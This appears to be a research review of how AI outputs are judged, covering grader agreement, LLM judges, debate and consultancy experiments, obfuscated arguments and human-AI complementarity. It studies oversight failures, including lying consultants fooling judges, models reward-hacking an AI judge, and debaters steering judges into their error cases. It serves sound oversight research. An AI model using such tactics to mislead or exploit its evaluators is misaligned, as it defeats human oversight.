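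Two human experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as "only 5% below" the human figure. The accuracy gap this implies depends on how often the experts are right.

Suppose that each comparison has a correct answer, that each expert finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Ignoring ties, two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time must be right about 74% of the time. On these assumptions, the grader is eight points less accurate than the experts. Even a perfect grader would agree with any single expert only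 82% of the time, and the remaining 18% would look like the grader's mistakes.

The majority verdict of three such experts would raise the ceiling to about 91%. But if the experts share errors, their agreement overstates their accuracy. For instance, if most of them prefer polished formatting to correct figures, a judge with the same preference will appear better than one without it.

There are signs that AI judges share biases. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026) reported that three small models from different companies, judging GDPval tasks, agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. The measure differs slightly from OpenAI's, but the models were about as consistent with one another as the professionals had been,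 if not more so. This agreement could mean that the models were accurate, or that they had learned similar habits from similar data.

Agreement was highest on the work of weaker models, which graders could easily tell from a professional's. As models approach or pass professional standards, the comparisons become closer and the verdicts less reliable. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3%. A record of wins and losses does not distinguish catastrophic work from work that was only slightly worse.

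### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same conversations

Neither of OpenAI's tests compares experts with laypeople. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) does, using 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three AI models rated the replies on 21 dimensions from four sets of questions.

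Because the ratings were on scales of three to seven points, they used weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. The model they analysed in most detail, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median agreement of 0.60 with the experts, and the crowd workers had 0.33. The medians conceal large differences between dimensions:

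| Dimension | Experts with one another | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

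The last two columns compare the model and the crowd with the median of the three experts' ratings. Because the median is steadier than any one expert's ratings, the model looks slightly better against the experts than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

Experts agreed most where they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and the model did well on the same dimensions. Its worst result, 0.17, was on whether a reply dismissed the person's feelings, which is probably the most important thing to catch in a chatbot that talks to distressed people. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites the range from 0.17 to 0.86 as a reason not to replace experts based on one overall agreement figure. She adds that high agreement does not prove that the model and the experts are rating the same quality.

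#### What the crowd workers got wrong

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 dimensions. They also misread particular replies, which a developer could not correct by subtracting a fixed amount from their ratings. In one conversation, a supporter answers that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, while three others rated it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding. At least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations in that dataset that the experts judged dismissive, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

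Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level, as one would expect if the workers tend to make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that training did not close the gap, based on one dataset whose crowd workers had received an hour of training. Those workers were still much worse than the experts at recognising attempts to explore a person's feelings, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.76, but they did very well at recognising warmth. No untrained group rated the same conversations, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

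The experts had little or no training in these particular questions either. Communication researchers normally train coders together until they reach a set level of agreement, so Kumar and colleagues regard their figures for expert agreement as a lower bound. But some of the agreement gained through training may come only from coders adopting a common convention.

### Disagreements that more expertise would not settle

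For part of the data, the people who had sought support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six dimensions, the crowd workers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both crowd workers and support-seekers may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree even if the crowd workers had no insight into how the support-seekers felt. The result still raises the question of whose ratings should count. An expert in communication knows more about which replies tend to help, but the person who sought support is better placed to judge whether they felt understood.

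HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 26% of cases about emergency referrals, and OpenAI lists tolerance for risk as one reason. A doctor who sends more patients to hospital will catch more heart attacks but also cause more needless visits. Research can establish how many of each, but medical training can't determine how many needless visits are worth one heart attack caught in time. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers also often disagreed about whether urging unnecessary emergency care counts as a significant error.

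A developer who treats the majority view on such questions as ground truth trains the model to adopt the majority's values. With two graders per case, the developer cannot tell whether a split means that one doctor was careless, that both lacked information, or that they weigh risks differently. More graders would help, because a split of nine to one among ten doctors suggests a slip, while five to five suggests an ambiguous case or a real difference of opinion. Asking the graders for their reasons would help too. A disagreement about values calls for a representative group or an explicit policy rather than a more senior panel.

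### The supply and price of expert graders

Few reliable figures exist for how many specialists AI companies employ as graders. Advertisements usually do not name the hiring company, and those who take the work must sign non-disclosure agreements, as CBS News reported. For medicine, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, or about 2,700 each on average. If each review took five minutes, the work would take around 58,000 hours and cost about $12 million at $200 an hour.

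Reviews took much longer in GDPval, where a grader's first assessment of a task averaged 109 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours to do the task. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. At 109 minutes each, these would take about 3,600 hours, although repeat gradings were probably faster. Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages to estimate the cost of one review at $86, or about $170,000 per model. They acknowledge that professionals this experienced cost more than the median.

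Companies mostly hire graders through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Built In found one platform advertising $20 to $40 an hour for generalists and $90 to $200 for people with credentials such as a chemistry doctorate. CBS News found advertised rates of up to $350 for psychiatry. PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys by October 2026. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists. An expert's hour can cost ten or twenty times as much as a generalist's, so it is worth finding out where generalists judge well enough.

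Screening relies mainly on credentials and interviews. According to Fortune (2026), an AI system gives Mercor's applicants an interview tailored to their field, and staff review it. OpenAI used a more demanding process to choose reviewers for GDPval's tasks. Its researchers first read every task and identified the experts who consistently wrote good ones. They trained these experts as reviewers and gave the best of them further training as lead reviewers, who then found and mentored others. Patwardhan and colleagues did not test whether selecting people for the quality of their own work and then training them produces more accurate reviewers than checking credentials.

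The current supply of graders also depends on the job market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who grade in their spare time, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Many of them might stop grading if their own professions were hiring. Specialists who are still in demand have less reason to start, and organisations that need their judgement have to compete with patients or clients for their time.

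## Non-experts judging debates between better-informed advisers

A good procedure might make up for some of what an evaluator doesn't know. Common-law courts rely on this when jurors who know no forensic chemistry hear from an expert on each side. AISI's agenda describes scalable oversight methods as ways to reduce hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. If such a method worked, oversight would need many people who can follow an argument, but far fewer who could have produced it themselves.

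Researchers test such methods by sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and that GPQA was built to support. Experts still have to check the non-experts' results, but only to validate the method, so a few experts could validate a procedure that many non-experts then use.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They chose tasks that specialists could do but that neither unaided laypeople nor the models of the time could, and let laypeople discuss the questions with an unreliable chat assistant. The laypeople did better with the assistant than either they or the model did alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to succeed, and found that people's knowledge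 of things the models did not know had probably contributed. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A cleaner test uses judges with no relevant knowledge of their own.

### How debate and consultancy experiments work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, first proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, which would learn by arguing against copies of themselves. Most experiments since have skipped the training and looked only at the judging. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created an expertise gap by hiding a text. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story, about 28,000 characters long on average, and their judges had not. A debate went as follows:

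1. The judge read a question about the story and two possible answers, and said how likely each was to be right.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the answers, wrote opening arguments without seeing each other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn. Each reply could contain up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine.
4. After each round the judge revised the probabilities, then either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue.

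In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right 50% of the time. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads about as much as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one system seeks a person's approval and may be arguing for something false.

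Judges earned a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Judges score best on average by reporting their real beliefs. Answering "50–50" and stopping at once scores −1, while assigning 95% to the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before any penalty for continuing.

### Results when the judge cannot see the text

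Michael and colleagues used 19 people as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and also tried GPT-4 as the adviser. The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, but all its advisers were AI models. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The models in both experiments are now outdated, but the experiments remain the clearest measurements of how people judge debates.

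| Judges and advisers | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In the 2023 rows, "about 50%" reflects the judges' own starting probabilities, which were nearly always close to even. The figures for human judges who can read the story are estimates.

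With good advisers, people who had not read the story were nearly as accurate as people who had. On average, human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story and their debates ended after 2.7 rounds, compared with four for consultancies. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by answering "50–50" at the start and stopping, because judges lost points for long sessions and even more for confident mistakes.

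GPT-4 did poorly as a debater in 2023 because it was bad at using evidence, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, whereas human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled them in 40% of sessions. This made consultancy look safer than it is, which fits Irving and Askell's earlier worry that some experiments would succeed only because the liars were unskilled.

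How judges' accuracy changes as advisers get better therefore matters more than any single accuracy figure. Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the advisers were and measured the effect on AI judges. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than it helped their opponents, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. If this holds for much stronger systems, debate will become more useful as models improve, and ordinary approval ratings will become less useful. However, they only selected persuasive arguments and did not train models to deceive.

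Human judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or at least nine minutes on each. Some of that time could be spent on second opinions. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or merely gave an honest debater several chances to find the right quotation.

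All of this depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. The judge needs care but no expertise to read a few quoted sentences of ordinary English and decide which answer they fit.

### When the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability

Debaters can give a judge a missing quotation more easily than they can explain organic chemistry. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. On exam questions, Claude 2 did no better after reading arguments between GPT-4 debaters than when it answered directly. They tried GPQA too, and had the impression that the debaters themselves did not know enough to argue persuasively.

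*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) examined this more systematically, using AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that study, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. It also reports that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

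More argument can partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained models against an AI judge. In one version a critic attacked the model's answer, and in another the model could also reply to the critic. A deliberately weakened judge that saw the reply reached nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge without it. But the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated during training at about the same rate, from a lower starting point, so the reply did not stop the models from learning to exploit the judge.

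#### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

The science-fiction judges had no prior opinion about the stories, but people overseeing real work often start with one that may be wrong. Rahman and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by dividing human and AI judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Debate again beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues note that these human judges gained less than those in their own study, who started from lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

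Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts online to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

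The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is poor accuracy for an overseer. The percentages imply about 92 judges. With that many, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the final figure is consistent with guessing. These debaters had no hidden text to quote from and argued in three turns of at most 100 words each, so judges had to decide between competing assertions. That is much closer to what a layperson faces when two experts disagree. The task was fairly simple, and no domain experts had verified the statements.

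Combining judges' verdicts helped here too, with votes weighted by confidence reaching 65.3% accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. AISI asks whether raters should confer, and this result is some evidence for collecting separate verdicts.

AI judges in the same study had mixed results. When no belief was planted in them beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma's decline is what the threshold model predicts for a judge below the threshold. But people improved even though they presumably knew less about these topics than any of the large models, so the threshold does not depend only on how much the judge knows.

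### Differences between judges, and the effect of practice

Accuracy varied between individual judges, but less in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates each judge's skill from the effect of the procedure. Its estimates imply that in human debates, a judge one standard deviation above average in skill would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79%. In human consultancies, the figures are 86% and 60%. These estimates are rough because there were only about eight human debates per participant. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern among their 21 judges, and traced the extra variation in consultancy to sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

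Debate therefore depends less on the judge's skill at questioning, because the opponent supplies evidence that the judge would otherwise have to draw out. In about half of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a lying consultant. An organisation using debate could be less selective about its judges, which may save more money than the higher average accuracy does.

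Some people may still be unusually good at judging. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. An average judge would get 18 out of 18 debates right about 4% of the time, so luck could easily explain one perfect record among the 19 participants, but less easily two.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether judges can be trained. Michael and colleagues told every judge the correct answer after each debate and held sessions to discuss what had gone wrong, so there was no group without feedback for comparison. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with other judges and how good their explanations were. Irving and Askell had hoped for filters like this one, which works without ground truth. But the people who were dropped did not judge the final questions,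 so it is unknown how much the filter improved accuracy. Judges received no feedback after the training phase, and their accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% over successive batches of questions. That makes a large effect of practice unlikely, although the questions and debaters changed too. In Carro and colleagues' study, each person judged only one debate.

Training might have prevented some of the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues' judges got about two dozen human debates wrong. In 38% of these, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Judges can be taught to read carefully, and a rule requiring a second round would keep them from stopping too early, with no training needed. In 46%, however, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The equivalent figure in Khan and colleagues' debates was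 67%, so better advisers would probably have helped more than better judges.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate works only if the honest side can show where the other side is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that it often cannot. They had been running debates between people on physics questions and had found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by adding a form of cross-examination, where the rules let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know what was said later in the debate. They had no way to counter what they called obfuscated arguments.

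An obfuscated argument is a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that mathematicians can prove is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false. To identify which one, the honest debater would have to make progress on finding the factors, which is far harder than proving they exist.

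A judge could probably learn to distrust that argument. The physics versions were harder to spot because honest arguments were also long and depended on every step being right. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 30 steps at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano also found that to side with the honest debater, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about a small physics claim at the end of some honest arguments. They thought this was probably too much to ask of a person.

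Their explanation is relevant to how far a procedure can replace expertise. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They rely on concepts that took years to learn and on a sense of when to apply them. If an expert breaks the argument into steps a layperson can follow, it may become so long that the expert can no longer find the mistakes in it. Michael and colleagues saw little obfuscation in their debates, but their debaters could settle most points by quoting a sentence.

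Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question small enough for a person to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

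The result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Many arguments are unstable. For example, a conclusion that depends on 100 independent claims all being true is only 37% likely if each claim is 99% likely, but 90% likely if each is 99.9% likely. The result also assumes that people answer the small questions at the bottom correctly. With this method, the judge does not need to be able to find the flaw in a long argument, but must still answer the last question reliably.

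### Irving's proposal for tolerating systematic errors

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asked whether the debate protocol could tolerate systematic errors by judges. His idea makes the debater's task harder and leaves the judges as they are. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is not. Bob may replace the human judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of questions with any answers he likes.

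If Alice can still win, her conclusion does not depend on any small set of human judgements. Bob can defeat an argument that rests on one judgement by overriding it, but an argument with several separate lines of support may survive. Irving shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such a robust argument exists. Bob could never list every answer he would replace, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving leaves that problem open.

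The judge therefore has to be right about all but a fraction ε of questions, and Irving points out that the error rate depends heavily on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters choose what to ask and could learn to steer every debate into that 1%. Measurements on ordinary questions therefore do not show how often people would be wrong about the questions that trained debaters actually put to them.

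Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when the questions have no known answers. He also doubted that robust arguments would be common, because the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions. Bob could then override the human answers to all of them and stay within his limit.

Irving replied that in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time could produce better answers to compare with the judges'. The work might be manageable. If a team checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the judges' error rate was below 1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. The team would have to repeat the checks whenever further training changed the questions that debaters asked, and its own error rate would have to be well below the limit it was testing.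 Specialists disputed about 15% of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, although the final questions in a debate should be much easier than the exam's.

His other suggestion was to raise ε until the AI systems could no longer make progress on their task, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method bases ε on how much caution developers can apply without halting progress, which may have little to do with how often the judges are wrong.

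## Ordinary raters working with AI assistance

A debate gives the judge two opposed advisers. There are two simpler arrangements: an ordinary rater works with one AI assistant, or a model judges some items and people judge the rest. Raters from online pools cost far less than specialists, so developers could use many of them if AI help made them accurate enough.

The aim is what researchers call complementarity, where people and a model together give more accurate answers than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular task and dataset. This standard is demanding because the team has to beat its better member, which is now often the model. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the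 two alone.

### Sharing fact-checks between people and a model

Researchers at Google DeepMind started with fact-checking, where they could get fairly objective reference answers. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project's early stages, Bridgers (2024) described a form of sandwiching in which the AI assistant was better at fact-checking than ordinary raters but worse than experts.

The results appeared in *Human AI complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, who used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, with reference verdicts from trained fact-checkers. Their model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

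The model was right 87.7% of the time. Raters from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to the raters and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which probably inflated the result slightly.

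They then tried nine forms of assistance on the harder sentences. The table shows individual raters' accuracy with no assistance and with two of these forms. The "about 45%" in the last row follows from the other figures in that row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
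| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did best when the model was right, but far worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people follow bad advice on questions they would have judged better alone. As Bridgers pointed out in her talk, an overall improvement can hide this harm, so researchers have to look separately at the cases the model gets wrong. The only assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing raters just search results and quotations, apparently because they still had to reach their own verdict.

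When raters with quotations voted on the harder sentences, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, though, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped raters from this pool, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

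The improvement is some evidence that ordinary raters can learn this task, but Jain and colleagues did not run a controlled trial of practice. Some of the gain could have come from weaker raters dropping out, or from raters taking more time over each sentence. Raters averaged about 25 judgements an hour in the first round and 13 in the last, although the later figure includes assisted raters.

### Consulting a model that is usually right

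A rater who knows that a model is usually right may find it hard to do better than by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias*. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, so a rater who always copied it would score 75%.

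In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, talked to the model and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

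Seven minutes per question may have been too little in the first experiment, and participants could not look anything up. The second experiment therefore paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%.

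Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. Working through the list may also have distracted people from better ideas of their own. But the group without the list did not beat the model either, and its members became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and finding a source for one of them can feel like confirming the whole answer. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

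Ten more people answered the questions using web search but no AI. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 percentage points, about twice what luck alone would produce over 48 questions. The standard deviations in the groups that saw the model's answers were 4 and 6 points.

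Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, and they were not randomly assigned to their group. Still, the pattern suggests that some people are considerably better at this work, and that showing everyone the model's answer first moves both good and bad evaluators' accuracy towards the model's. An organisation that shows good evaluators the model's answer first could therefore lose much of the benefit of having found them. Recchia and colleagues also trained a model on research records from the two best performers, but its answers were no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

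### A wider range of tasks, and Sampura Research

The fact-checking result did not carry over well to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and recruited more than 420 raters from Prolific. On the test questions, groups of up to three raters scored 49.9% by majority vote, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence scored 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone, a difference well within chance.

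People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left little room for people to improve on the model's accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to those questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed raters its two most likely answers with explanations. This raised the raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but the 5-point rise on those it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant.

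Jain and others have since left DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a non-profit, with an initial $11 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Its first goal is to build better judges, which can be people, models or combinations of the two. It plans to compare judges on a public leaderboard and later test the best ones in AI companies' training and evaluation. Its founders think researchers too often replace human judges with models because models are cheaper and faster to experiment with.

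### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study by Sampura's staff and their collaborators, used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which statements about a culture were true. Two datasets concerned deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The 416 raters came from Prolific and earned $15 for a session of about an hour. Three people rated each item in each of three conditions, one without assistance and two with it, for a total of 35,613 judgements.

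The most common answer among the three raters counted as the committee's answer. Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. To find out how much each could add to the other, Shi and colleagues defined two quantities. Let H be 1 if the committee is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be the same for the model. Then

Opportunity: Ω = Pr(H = 1 and A = 0)

Risk: R = Pr(H = 0 and A = 1)

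Opportunity is the share of items on which replacing the model's answer with the committee's would correct an error. Risk is the share on which it would introduce one. The study's figures give the following breakdown:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

An ideal chooser would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, so it would fail only on the 22% of items that both got wrong. Its accuracy would be Pr(A = 1) + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Its gain over the better of the two sides is always the smaller of Ω and R, which here is 12.7 points.

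The opportunity depends on how much the committee's errors overlap with the model's, as well as on average accuracy. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. But the committee and the model tended to fail on the same items, which reduced the opportunity by about nine points.

### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

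Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

With AI assistance, committees were right about two fifths less often on items the assisting model got wrong on its own. Their accuracy on these items fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. Overall accuracy fell slightly to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and rose to 64.5% with Gemini's.

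Gemini was right on about 63.4% of items. Its help made committees 11.5 points more accurate on those items and 14.4 points less accurate on the other 36.6%, so their overall accuracy rose by two points (0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = 7.3 − 5.3). But an organisation that already has Gemini's answers needs people only for the items Gemini gets wrong, and the assistance made them worse on those. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Gemini or an unassisted committee had it would have given 76.6% accuracy. With assisted committees, the figure would have been only about 71.4%, even though those committees were more accurate overall.

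Offering raters several answers did not solve the problem. On the reply-preference items where the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on its list was right, only 16% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking, but the rationale that led Sonnet to that answer may also have convinced them. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

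Splitting up a task can also cause mistakes the model would not have made alone. One question was to identify a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. One of three unassisted raters correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn. Gemini's final answer was also right, but the assisted raters saw only its intermediate questions and some of its answers to them. Each of the three assisted raters started from a different suggested fact and chose a different wrong director.

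#### Limits of the comparison

The assistance may not have caused all of these differences. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so different kinds of people may have taken part in each. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings for the robot dataset, about 175 each. Each form of assistance used a different model, so the results cannot show which form is better. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. This may explain why committees' accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions on one of those datasets, a set of factual search questions.

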